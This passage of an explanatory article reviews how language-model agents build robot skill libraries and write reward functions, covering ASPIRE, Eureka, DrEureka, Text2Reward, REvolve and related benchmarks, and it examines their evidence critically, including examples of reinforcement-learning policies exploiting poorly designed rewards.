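If an agent keeps patching a bad approach without success, ASPIRE can use evolutionary search to look for a new one. The agent writes several programs, runs them all, and uses the best three and the records of what went wrong to write the next batch. In one task, pushing a plate to a stove, success on new layouts rose from 0% to 80% in a single round. But progress can be erratic because the search picks programs using only a few practice layouts. In another task, success on new layouts over successive rounds was 62%, 60%, 60%, 18% and 86%.

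The coordinator also runs the curriculum, choosing each task based partly on gaps in the library. After the last task, it can retry early ones with low scores.

With Claude Opus 4.6, ASPIRE averaged 72% on 60 short LIBERO-Pro tasks. CaP-Agent0, an earlier coding agent with a fixed library of nine functions, averaged 18%, and π0.5, a VLA, averaged 13%. ASPIRE practised each task on 15 layouts and was then tested on 50 others, while CaP-Agent0 wrote a new program for each test layout and could retry. The comparison therefore shows the value of practice, but it doesn't show how much the library itself contributed.

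The tests of ASPIRE's parts don't isolate the library's effect either. Adding the detailed records and repairs raised success from 14% to 62%, and evolutionary search raised it to 72%, but the 62% version already had the library. Lu and colleagues also ran newer models on ten of the tasks, with an empty library and with skills carried over from task to task. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 97.0% with skills carried over, compared with 90.6%, 94.4% and 99.2% from an empty library. These differences are small and could easily be chance. When Lu and colleagues repeated the empty-library test three times with Opus 4.6, success on one task was 0%, 100% and 0%.

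### Does the library help with new robot tasks?

The clearest test of the library is on tasks that were not used to build it. Lu and colleagues collected skills from up to 90 simulated tasks, then had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs for ten longer tasks. Each of these ten had one version with objects in new positions and another with a changed instruction. The agent wrote one program for each version, with no debugging or retries, and ran it on 50 layouts.

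| Tasks used to build the library | New positions | Changed instruction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| 25 | 5.6% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
| 50 | 13.8% | 29.2% | 21.5% |
| 90 | 22.6% | 38.3% | 30.5% |

This is good evidence that the skills help, since only the library changed and the average rose at every step. CaP-Agent0 scored 3.8% on the same tasks, about the same as ASPIRE with an empty library.

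The individual results are much less steady. The full library did better than an empty one on 9 of the 20 versions and worse on 2, while success stayed at zero on the other 9. When the library grew from 50 source tasks to 90, success rose on 7 versions and fell on 8, but the average still went up because the gains were larger than the losses. For example, success at putting cream cheese and butter in a basket rose from 6% to 94% with new positions, while success at turning on a stove and placing a moka pot on it fell from 68% to 26% with the changed instruction.

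Some of these drops may come from skills that misled the agent, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge can happen. Others may be due to chance, because each result depends on a single program. Writing several programs for each task and library size would help distinguish these causes.

The library may also matter less as models improve. When Claude Opus 5.5 could practise these longer tasks, debug its programs and use skills from earlier tasks, it succeeded 97.9% of the time. It averaged 99% across all 80 LIBERO-Pro tasks.

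Lu and colleagues also retried five of the longer tasks that Claude Opus 5 had done badly on, this time with the full library. Four improved, including one that went from 0% to 72%. But the agent also had more time to debug, which could explain some or all of the improvement.

A coding agent wrote programs for three tasks on a physical two-armed robot, with and without a skill from simulation. The robot and its primitives differed from those in the simulator.

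| Task | Successes without skill | Successes with skill | Tokens without skill | Tokens with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 8.7 million | 5.1 million |
| Lift a soda can | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 61.9 million | 6.6 million |
| Open and push a drawer | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 334.9 million | 81.7 million |

Tokens are the pieces of text that the model reads and writes, so counting them gives a rough measure of its work. The reductions in token use are large enough to suggest that the skills helped, even with only three tasks. However, the researchers chose the relevant skill for each task themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent could find the right skill in a large library.

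In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra used the same robot to solve a Rubik's Cube and saved skills as text. It failed in the first episode and succeeded in the next two, and the time per completed turn fell from about 17 minutes to 8 and then 3. All three episodes took place in one session, so the model could also draw on its memory of earlier attempts. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) calls it an open problem whether a written skill adds anything when an agent already remembers a success.

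### What goes wrong with stored skills

A faulty skill can enter a library if the check on new skills makes a mistake. Wang and colleagues found that Voyager's critic sometimes missed real successes. For example, it did not recognise spider string as proof that the agent had killed a spider. The critic can also accept a failure, which is more damaging. Smyth and Suglia gave it screenshots and had it judge 50 attempts to build simple structures. It marked 20 as successes, but two of those were failed pyramids, which are harder to judge than an item in an inventory.

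Other skills are too specific. Voyager prompts the model to write general functions that check for the items they need, but one reprinted skill mines exactly ten blocks of a certain stone, and only below a certain depth. It also tries to equip an iron pickaxe without checking that the agent has one. The skill will fail if a later program calls it when the agent has no iron pickaxe, even if it worked before.

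Most 2026 measurements of these problems come from office work, software and research tasks, and may not fully apply to robots. A skill in these studies is usually a folder of instructions, sometimes with code. The harness shows the model a short description of each skill, and the model selects which skills to open.

*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) examines 125 confirmed failures caused by skills. Only two came from using a skill on a task outside its scope. The rest came from problems such as mismatches with the software environment, mistakes in how the skill carried out the task, or files saved in the wrong place. Skills can also lead agents away from simpler solutions. In *SkillsBench* (2026), a skill for adaptive cruise control led agents to build a more elaborate optimiser than they needed, and their success rate fell by 5.6 percentage points.

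Irrelevant skills seem to harm weaker models more. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents searched a collection that contained only general skills, none written for their tasks. Claude scored 38.4%, 3 points higher than with no skills. Kimi fell from 21.8% without skills to 19.8%, and Qwen fell from 20.5% to 19.7%. These drops are small, but they suggest that using poorly matched skills can be worse than using none.

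As a library grows, agents more often fail to open any skill than open the wrong one. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills. Agents usually found the right skill when it was the only one, but did noticeably worse with ten, mostly because they opened nothing. They rarely chose the wrong skill, except when descriptions were broad and overlapped. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) reports the same pattern and finds that hiding the irrelevant descriptions largely fixes it. Voyager similarly narrows the choice by retrieving five skills before GPT-4 starts writing. Selecting skills in advance may, however, leave out one that the agent needs later in the task.

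Testing skills before keeping them should remove some of the bad ones. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), agents wrote skills and used them immediately on the same financial task without testing them first, and the skills usually didn't help. In *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026), one agent attempts questions, another studies its failures and proposes a new or revised skill, and a third writes the skill. The system then tests the skill on separate validation questions and keeps several of the best-scoring versions of the agent, so it tends to discard changes that lower the score.

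With Claude Opus 4.5, this raised accuracy from 60.6% to 67.9% on questions about US Treasury documents, and from 26.6% to 38.7% on questions that required searching the web. A skill from the web questions, which tells the agent to search more thoroughly before answering, also raised accuracy on a different web benchmark from 43.5% to 48.8%. The evidence is limited. Alzubi and colleagues ran each version of the Treasury test only once and chose its skills using 17 validation questions. The gain on the second web benchmark is about seven more correct answers out of 128.

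The search skill is useful because it improves how the agent works, without adding facts about the questions. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this to be typical in *Demystifying Agent Skills*. The skill gave the agent a steadier procedure in 65.7% of the cases they studied and supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5%. ASPIRE's lesson about approaching a table from several directions is similar. It can transfer to another room or robot only if the path fails there for the same reason.

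A skill that passes its first test can become unhelpful later. ASPIRE tests each skill once, when it enters the library, and doesn't check how it works alongside skills added afterwards. Lu and colleagues recommend retesting skills as the library grows, removing those that no longer help, and ranking the rest by relevance to each new task.

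## How does a language model write a reward function?

A skill library can only combine movements that the robot's primitives already provide. No standard primitive spins a pen through the fingers of a robot hand, and a person would struggle to program one. For movements like this, a language model can instead write a reward function, but finding a good one can take many training runs.

### The reward design problem

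In 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto pointed out that the reward an agent learns from need not be the measure its designer cares about. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods for automating reward design, writes the resulting problem as

R* ∈ arg max E[F(A(R))].

R is a candidate reward function, A(R) is the policy that reinforcement learning produces from it, and F is the task metric, which scores how well that policy does the real task. E is an average over training runs, because two runs on the same reward can produce different policies. The best reward function is the one whose policies score highest on F on average, even if its formula looks nothing like F.

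Training on F directly is difficult when early attempts rarely succeed. In one simulated task, two robot hands have to bring the spout of a kettle to a bucket. F is 1 if the spout is within 5 centimetres of the bucket and 0 otherwise. The network controls the hands with 52 numbers at every step, and at the start of training these numbers are close to random. The spout almost never reaches the bucket, so nearly every attempt scores 0, and the scores don't separate promising attempts from hopeless ones.

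Researchers call a reward like this sparse. A dense reward also gives credit for partial progress, such as moving the fingers closer to the kettle's handle. Some task metrics are already fairly dense. For a humanoid learning to run, for example, F can be the distance it gains at each step.

Dense rewards are hard to write because the designer has to balance several terms, and a policy may learn to earn reward from one term without doing the task. In a 2023 survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards could be better.

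### Eureka's search

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 do this trial and error. One search works roughly like this:

```python
best, feedback = None, ""
for iteration in range(5):
    rewards = [llm(task, env_code, feedback) for _ in range(16)]
    runs = [train_and_score(r) for r in rewards]   # one training run each
    winner = max(runs, key=lambda run: run.F)
    if best is None or winner.F > best.F:
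        best = winner
    feedback = reflect(winner)
```

`env_code` is the part of the simulator's source code that computes what the robot observes. It shows GPT-4 which variables are available, such as `object_pos` and `fingertip_pos`. A script leaves out the rest of the code, including the official reward. The prompt gives general advice on writing rewards, but no worked examples or task-specific hints.

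Some of the programs crash, but with 16 in a batch, at least one ran in the first round on every task. Programs that run can still vary widely in quality. When *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reran Eureka on a button-pressing task with eight candidates per round, all eight in one round ran without errors, but the best led to 89% success and the worst to 0%.

Eureka gives each candidate reward a full training run with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and selects the one whose policy scores highest on F. GPT-4 then writes the next batch by revising that candidate, even if an earlier round produced a better reward. Eureka stores the best reward from all rounds and returns it at the end.

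A search trains up to 80 policies. Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task, or up to 400 training runs, and then trained five more policies on the final reward to test it. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. So many training runs were practical because the simulator, Isaac Gym, can speed up training up to a thousandfold.

### Reward reflection

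If a policy scores 0 on F, the score alone doesn't show why the reward failed. Eureka therefore has each reward program return its individual terms as well as their total. It records these values throughout training, along with F, and includes them in the next prompt to GPT-4. Ma and colleagues call this reward reflection.

The prompt also includes instructions for using the numbers. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward. If a term hardly changes, GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or remove it. If one term is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should rescale that term to a similar range.

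Here is an invented example. A robot has to push a cube to a target, and the first reward is

r = exp(−g/0.2) + exp(−d/T),

where g is the distance from the gripper to the cube, d is the distance from the cube to the target, and T controls how quickly the second term falls with distance. The value of the second term depends heavily on T:

| Distance from cube to target | T = 0.05 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
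| 0.40 m | 0.0003 | 0.449 |
| 0.10 m | 0.135 | 0.819 |

Suppose the language model sets T = 0.05. Pushing the cube from 40 to 35 centimetres away then adds only 0.0006 to the reward, too little for the network to learn from. The robot might therefore learn to reach the cube but not to push it. The training record would then show, for example, the gripper term rising from 0.1 to 0.9 while the cube term stays at 0.00 and no attempt succeeds.

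Because the term is flat, the model changes T to 0.5. The same 5-centimetre push now adds 0.047. In the next record, the cube term rises from 0.45 to 0.82 and stops there, so the cube usually ends up about 10 centimetres short. With T = 0.5, moving it from 10 to 5 centimetres away adds only 0.09, compared with 0.23 when T = 0.05. The model could therefore use both a wide term to guide the cube from far away and a narrow term to guide it over the last few centimetres.

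One of Eureka's published logs shows a similar diagnosis. GPT-4 had rewarded a simulated humanoid for speed and for keeping its torso high. During training, the speed term rose from 1 to 204, while the posture term stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 noted that the posture term had little effect. It divided speed by 5 and height by 10 inside their exponentials, and added a penalty for using energy. These changes made the posture term even flatter but shrank the speed term much more, so posture counted for more relative to speed. The humanoid's score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

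GPT-4's explanations are not always correct. In another log, it added what it called a penalty for spinning an object too fast. The penalty was exp(−10(ω − 5)) for any speed ω above 5. This equals 0.61 at 5.05 but almost nothing at 6, so the penalty is large just above the limit and negligible at much higher speeds. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Because Eureka selects rewards by their results, it can keep one based on a mistaken idea if the policy happens to do well. It can also keep one because of a lucky run, since it trains each candidate only once.

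### What Eureka achieved

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine of the tasks, such as making a humanoid run or a quadcopter hover, came with Isaac Gym. The other 20 came from the Dexterity benchmark, in which two robot hands do things like open a bottle or throw an object from one hand to the other.

Eureka's rewards matched or beat the official human-written ones on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, or 83% of the total. The paper's abstract says that Eureka outperforms experts on 83% of tasks, so it seems to count ties as wins.

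The average improvement over the human rewards was 52%. For the Isaac tasks, Ma and colleagues used the score

(Eureka − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|,

where "Sparse" is the result of training directly on F. A score of 1 means that Eureka did as well as the human reward. This score can become very large when the human reward barely improves on sparse training. For example, if sparse training succeeds 10% of the time, the human reward 15% and Eureka 70%, the score is 12. To limit this effect, the researchers capped each task's score at 3 before averaging.

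When GPT-4 received only the task metric F as feedback, without the values of the individual reward terms, the average score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger drops for more complex robots. Writing 32 candidate reward functions at once also gave worse results than writing two rounds of 16.

Later evidence suggests that feedback matters less on easier tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* ran Eureka on ten tasks for a single robot arm. One round of 80 candidates, with no feedback, did about as well on average as ten rounds of eight. With 16 candidates in total, several rounds did better than one on three tasks and about as well on most of the others. Newer models may also write better first drafts than GPT-4 did. Feedback is probably most useful when the first batch contains no good reward.

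Eureka's rewards often differed quite a lot from the human ones. Ma and colleagues compared the values that both rewards gave to the same moments of training and found mostly weak correlations, some of them negative, with lower correlations on harder tasks. One Eureka reward for opening a cabinet drawer had a correlation of −0.30 with the human reward but scored 11.98 on the scale above. This Eureka reward includes the term exp(20x), where x is how far the drawer is open in metres. The term is worth 1 when the drawer is closed, about 7 at 10 centimetres and about 2,400 at 39 centimetres, which is roughly where the task counts as done. The two terms for reaching and gripping the handle are worth at most 1 each.

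Two rewards can correlate weakly and still favour the same behaviour, since they may differ only in how they score partial progress. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used a distance measure that removes many such differences, where 0 means two rewards have the same best policies. On the ten arm tasks, Eureka's rewards were about 0.2 from the official ones, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Later rounds didn't bring them any closer, and rewards closer to the official ones didn't produce better policies.

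Ma and colleagues also used Eureka to teach a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen. They first used a Eureka reward to train a policy to turn the pen to random orientations. They then continued training with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations that made up a spin. The hand learned to spin the pen many times in a row. It couldn't complete a single spin after the first stage alone, or when it trained on the spinning sequence from scratch. Success therefore depended on both the reward and the two-stage curriculum, which the researchers chose themselves.

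### How strong were the human rewards?

The expert researchers who created the benchmarks wrote the human rewards. The comparison also favoured these rewards in one way, because Ma and colleagues kept the PPO settings that had been tuned to work well with them.

But some of the human rewards were poor. The one for the kettle task led to only 11% success. Its term for bringing the spout to the bucket applies only when the fingers of both hands are close to the handles they should hold. In the published training log, the left hand usually stayed too far away, so this term remained near zero. Ma and colleagues gave the reward to Eureka as a starting point, and one round of revision raised success to 91%. An expert who had seen the same log might well have found the problem too.

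Eureka also searched more than the benchmark designers did. It could train hundreds of policies for each task and choose the reward that scored highest on F, the same metric used in the final comparison. The designers may have stopped once their reward worked reasonably well. Eureka clearly improves on the published benchmark rewards, but the experiment doesn't show that it would beat an expert with the same number of training runs.

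*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found a smaller advantage on other benchmarks. It compared policies trained on GPT-4's rewards, written without a long search, with policies trained on expert rewards on 17 robot-arm tasks. GPT-4's rewards were about as good or better on 13 tasks, but clearly better on only four. Here too, the training settings had been tuned for the expert rewards. The gap between rewards written by language models and those written by people thus depends a lot on which human rewards are used for comparison and how much searching the model can do.

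### Text2Reward and Language to Rewards

Text2Reward gives GPT-4 a short description of the environment as Python classes, which list the robot's parts, the objects and their properties. An expert has to write this description. If the reward code crashes, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again, which reduced the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost none. The system can also show GPT-4 a reward function that an expert wrote for a similar task, which helped considerably on two of the harder tasks.

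Text2Reward improves a reward using human feedback, so it doesn't need a task metric. A person watches a video of the trained policy and describes what should change. For example, Xie and colleagues wanted a four-legged robot to lie down, but the first policy made it lie on its back. After a person said which way up its body should be, GPT-4 rewrote the reward, and the next policy made the robot lie down correctly. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 had started from an expert example. The improvement was smaller when it had started without one.

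The person giving feedback doesn't have to read the code, but does have to wait for a new training run after every comment. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, avoid this delay by leaving out the training. GPT-4 first describes the desired motion by filling in a template, then writes code that sets targets and weights for ready-made reward terms. The total reward is

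R = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ),

where rᵢ is how far the robot is from a target, nᵢ turns that error into a cost, and wᵢ is its weight. If a robot's body should be 0.5 metres high but is at 0.3 metres, and the weight is 2, this term contributes −0.4 when the cost is simply the size of the error.

A controller called MuJoCo MPC then uses a physics model to search for a sequence of movements that scores well. Like VoxPoser's planner, it carries out only the first movement before planning again. People can see the result immediately and ask for changes. In one demonstration, four instructions were enough to get a simulated four-legged robot to stand on two legs and moonwalk.

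Yu and colleagues tested 17 simulated tasks, some with a four-legged robot and others with a robot hand on an arm. They report that Language to Rewards reliably solved 90% of them, compared with 50% for a version of Code as Policies that had very few primitives. For the hand, for example, that version could move the palm to a position and open or close all the fingers, which makes it difficult to turn on a tap. The result shows how useful rewards are when suitable primitives are missing.

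The controller needs an accurate physics model and up-to-date positions for the objects. People also have to write a template for each type of robot, and GPT-4 can use only the reward terms they provide, which can hurt performance. Ma and colleagues tested the same kind of templates and reward terms with reinforcement learning in place of the controller. The resulting policies did about as well as policies trained on human-written rewards on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on complex ones.

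### Getting more from each training run

Eureka can waste training runs on near-duplicate reward functions. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) gives an example from one batch for a four-legged robot, in which two rewards use different variable names but the same logic, and each still gets a full training run.

CARD tries to reject bad reward functions before training by checking whether they score stored examples of successful attempts higher than failed ones. It also writes only one reward function per round. In the tests in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, CARD used about a tenth as much training as the other methods. It performed worse, but by less than one might expect with so much less training. Another method, ROSKA, starts each new policy from a blend of the previous best policy and random weights, so training doesn't start from scratch.

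Other methods try to keep good ideas from earlier rounds. Eureka always revises the best reward from the latest round, so one bad round can lead the search in the wrong direction. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges its rewards in a search tree and can return to an earlier branch. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores individual reward terms in a shared pool, where the language model can add, revise or delete them. If every new version of the pool does much worse than the best earlier result, the system goes back to the previous pool. Across 17 tasks, Liu and colleagues report improvements of 25.2% on movement tasks and 6.6% on manipulation tasks over earlier methods.

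Each paper uses its own models, tasks and training settings, so it is hard to know which of these ideas matter. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced a common test, BIRD, and used it to compare six published methods on up to 21 tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions, and every method except CARD trained 40 policies per search.

REvolve, which develops several separate groups of rewards, did best overall. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

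- keeping the version of a policy that earned the most reward during training, instead of the final version;
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback;
- judging candidates by task success;
- including the last four turns of the search in the prompt.

The 30 choices did not include starting from an earlier policy, as ROSKA does, or feedback on individual reward terms. They were tested on only nine tasks, and an idea that made no clear difference there might still help on tasks like the two-handed ones in Eureka. Even so, these results make it hard to accept that a new method is better based only on its own paper.

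### Searching without a task metric

Eureka can compare rewards only if someone has already written the metric F. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) criticises this dependence. F is easy to write for a task such as reaching a target, but much harder for one such as walking naturally. A metric can also fail to measure how the robot does the task, which is one way policies come to exploit their rewards.

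*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces F with a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. Its system, RDA, first divides the instruction into subtasks. For moving a package, these might be walking to it, standing behind it, touching it and pushing it to the target. The model watches videos of each trained policy, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains what went wrong. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score, then uses the explanations to revise it and, if necessary, the subtasks.

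RDA ran five rounds of four candidates each on 12 tabletop tasks, training 20 policies per search. Its policies succeeded 90% of the time and scored 0.95 out of 1 for following the instructions. Eureka used the same model and computing budget and also did well on these tasks, but only RDA solved the hardest one, plugging in a charger. On four humanoid tasks, the two methods had similar success rates, but RDA followed the instructions more closely.

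GPT-4.1 scored how well instructions were followed, while GPT-5 guided RDA's search. If the two models misjudge videos in similar ways, those scores could make RDA look better than it is. The success rates don't have this problem, because they came from the benchmarks' own metrics.

In the BIRD tests, RDA's results were less consistent on assistive and humanoid tasks. A camera can show whether a robot has pressed a button, but it may not show whether a robot has properly washed a patient in bed. Giving the judge more information could help. BIRD modified RDA so that the model also sees measurements from the simulator, and made four other changes, including the first of the helpful choices above. The new method, ERA-U, ranked above every published method in the BIRD tests except REvolve.

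ERA-U searches for a reward without using a task metric, but its development relied on one. Benchmark scores from 24 versions, tested on four tasks, guided changes to the design. Its ranking stayed the same when those tasks were excluded, so the design seems to transfer to other tasks in the same benchmarks. Someone with an entirely new task and no metric would still need another way to check that ERA-U works on it.

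## Do written rewards teach the intended behaviour, in simulation and on real robots?

A reward function can look sensible and still teach a robot unintended behaviour. Reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward, which may be a shortcut the designer never considered. Researchers call this problem reward hacking.

### When a fall earns more than a walk

Suppose a language model writes this reward for a walking robot:

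r = 10v + 2u,

where v is the forward speed in metres per second, and u is 1 while the robot is upright and 0 after it falls. The simulator adds up the reward once a second over a five-second trial. One policy walks steadily at 0.6 metres per second. Another lunges forward at 2 metres per second, falls after two seconds and stays on the ground.

| | Steady walk | Lunge and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Points for speed | 30 | 40 |
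| Points for staying upright | 10 | 4 |
| Total reward | 40 | 44 |
| Distance covered | 3 m | 4 m |
| Distance covered, or 0 if the robot has fallen | 3 m | 0 m |

The lunge earns more, so training pushes the network towards it. The reward includes a stability term, but falling loses only 6 points, while the extra speed gains 10. Raising the weight on stability from 2 to 4 would make the steady walk win. Whether a reward works can also depend on the training setup. With the original weight, the walk would win a ten-second trial, earning 80 points to the lunge's 44.

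Whether Eureka's search catches the mistake depends on the task metric F, which it measures for every policy it trains. Suppose F is the distance covered, but counts as 0 if the robot has fallen. The lunge then scores 0, which shows that the reward doesn't match F, and the search can reject that reward.

Now suppose F is the distance covered. The lunge scores 4 and the walk scores 3, so the search keeps the bad reward and GPT-4 builds on it in the next round. The search can't detect that F, the task metric, doesn't match what people want. Trying more rewards could make things worse by giving the search more chances to find a policy that exploits F.

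Published metrics can be misleading too. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2024) used a driving metric that gives credit for keeping to a target speed and staying near the planned route, and penalises collisions. In simulated heavy traffic, a policy trained on the best *REvolve* reward scored 0.68, not far below a human driver's 0.75, but its drives lasted only 135 steps on average, while the human completed all 1,000. A drive ends early if the car crashes or breaks the speed limits, and Hazra and colleagues suspect that the policy sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars.

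### How DrEureka prepares a policy for a real robot

Eureka measures F in a simulator, so a policy can also score well by relying on physics that the simulator gets wrong. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended Eureka to deal with this. In its main test, the Go1, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints, had to run forward at 2 metres per second. All training took place in simulation.

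The process starts with a safety instruction. The prompt tells GPT-4 that the policy will run on a real robot and should be steady. It also asks for a torso height of about 0.34 metres, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits. Eureka then searches for a reward as usual. The final reward multiplies five terms:

R = exp(−|v − 2|) · exp(−5|h − 0.34|) · exp(−5g) · L · exp(−0.1a).

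Here v is forward speed, h is torso height, g measures how far the body tilts, and a measures how much the motor commands have changed since the last step. L is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise.

The lunge example added its reward terms, so extra speed could make up for a fall. Multiplying them makes this much harder. A robot that runs at exactly 2 metres per second with its torso at 0.20 metres earns at most exp(−0.7), or about 0.50. One that runs at 1.7 metres per second with the right posture can earn up to 0.74. If any joint exceeds its limits, the reward is zero.

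DrEureka next estimates how much the physics can change before the policy fails. It changes one parameter at a time, such as friction or the robot's mass, and runs the policy in simulation. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds become the limits for that parameter. This is quick because it requires no new training. However, a policy that works on a slippery floor and with weak motors separately may fail when both occur together.

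The last step is domain randomisation, which means training a policy in many slightly different versions of the simulator. The policy can't rely on one exact value for friction or mass, so it has a better chance of coping with the real values, which nobody knows precisely. GPT-4 receives the limits from the previous step and chooses a range within them for each parameter. These are some of its choices for the Go1, in the simulator's units:

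| Parameter | Values tried | Values the policy tolerated | GPT-4's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Motor strength | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

GPT-4's output includes a reason for each choice. It keeps the changes in gravity small, for example, because they only have to imitate slight slopes. The prompt also includes a warning that more randomisation makes the task harder to learn.

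GPT-4 writes 16 sets of ranges, and DrEureka trains policies on each set with the same reward. DrEureka then tests all 16 configurations on the real robot. Choosing between them in simulation is difficult because each policy trains under different conditions, so the scores aren't comparable.

### Results on real robots

The Go1 ran along a five-metre track. The comparison policy used a reward and randomisation ranges that people had designed for earlier research.

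| Reward | Randomisation ranges | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| DrEureka | Human | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | Everything the policy tolerated | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The average of the 16 configurations is a fairer comparison with the human design than the best one, because the researchers identified the best only after testing all 16 on the robot. On average, DrEureka was about a quarter faster. But the human-designed policy's speed varied a lot between trials, and it had trained for a range of speeds instead of just 2 metres per second. DrEureka is at least competitive with the human design, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

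Most of the extra speed seems to come from the randomisation. With human-designed randomisation ranges, DrEureka's reward gave almost the same speed as the human reward, although the robot travelled further. GPT-4 also needed the limits from the tolerance tests. When it chose ranges without them, 15 of the 16 policies made jerky, dangerous movements, and many immediately triggered the motors' power protection.

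The safety instruction mattered even more. Ma and colleagues compared rewards written with and without it, using no randomisation in either case:

| Safety instruction | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| No | 1.83 | 0.00 |

Without the instruction, the simulated robot learned to run with its hip and three of its feet dragging on the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line. The reward had terms for speed, smooth commands and limited rotation, but none for keeping the torso up.

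Eureka's search could not have caught this problem, because the task metric measured only speed. At each step, it gave the policy a score of

exp(−(v − 2)²/0.25).

A robot running steadily at 1.83 metres per second scores 0.89, while one running at 1.70 scores 0.70. The metric therefore gives a higher score to the gait that failed on the real robot. The safety instruction leaves this metric unchanged, but it changes the rewards that GPT-4 writes, so the search has safer ones to choose from.

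People wrote DrEureka's safety instruction, which contains specific engineering advice, although the paper describes DrEureka as working without human supervision. The experiment shows that GPT-4 can turn this advice into a well-balanced reward, but not that it would have thought of the same precautions if the prompt had only asked it to be safe.

The second test used a robot hand with 16 joints, which had to rotate a cube for 20 seconds without seeing it. The human-designed policy turned the cube 3.24 radians on average, or about half a turn. DrEureka's best policy turned it 9.39 radians, or about one and a half turns. The paper's introduction calls this "nearly 300% more", but it is 190% more, or 2.9 times as much. DrEureka's policies averaged only 4.67 radians, which is still more than the human-designed policy, but they dropped the cube after 16.3 seconds on average, whereas the human-designed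 policy held it for the full 20.

In this task, the simulator sometimes reported extreme rotation speeds, so the researchers also made the task metric ignore any speed above 0.25 radians per second. This prevented a policy from getting a higher score by producing false readings.

In a third test, the Go1 balanced on a yoga ball, a task with no existing human design to compare against. It stayed on for an average of 15.4 seconds in the lab, where a person held it on a leash to keep it within a safe area, taking care not to pull it upwards. In an outdoor demonstration, it stayed on for more than four minutes. The simulator treated the ball as rigid, so the researchers again supplied missing knowledge by telling GPT-4 that the real one was hollow and bouncy. The test shows that the method can work on a new task with this kind of help.

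There is still little evidence from physical robots. Jena and colleagues list seven systems that use language models to write rewards or training curricula, and classify only DrEureka and Language to Rewards as evaluated on real robots. Ma and colleagues mention other LLM-guided training systems whose policies transferred to hardware, but say that people designed the transfer by hand.

### Asking people what they prefer

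When a task metric leaves out something important, people may still notice it in a video. In the Eureka paper, Ma and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run by having GPT-4 revise the reward in response to written human comments instead of the usual training statistics. They showed 20 people videos, in random order, of the resulting policy and of one trained on the best reward Eureka produced without human comments. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human feedback, which ran slightly slower but had the safer, more stable gait that the feedback had requested.

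The task metric here clearly doesn't match what people want, because it measured only forward progress. But the study compared just two policies on one task, so twenty people agreeing about one pair of videos doesn't show how often human feedback would help.

REvolve uses human judgements to select rewards for driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand. In every round, ten people each compared 20 pairs of videos lasting 30 to 40 seconds. They chose the video they preferred and ticked boxes to say what was good or needed improvement. GPT-4 then used this feedback to revise one reward or combine parts of two.

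Hazra and colleagues turned the choices into scores with the Elo system, which chess players use. Every policy starts at 1500. If policies A and B have ratings σ_A and σ_B, the expected result for A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400)).

A's rating then changes by 32 times the difference between the actual result and the expected result E, where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. For example, a policy rated 1500 has an expected result of 0.36 against one rated 1600. If it wins, it gains about 20 points, compared with 16 for beating an equally rated policy.

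New raters, who had not taken part in the search, judged the final policies:

| Elo rating | Driving | Running | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
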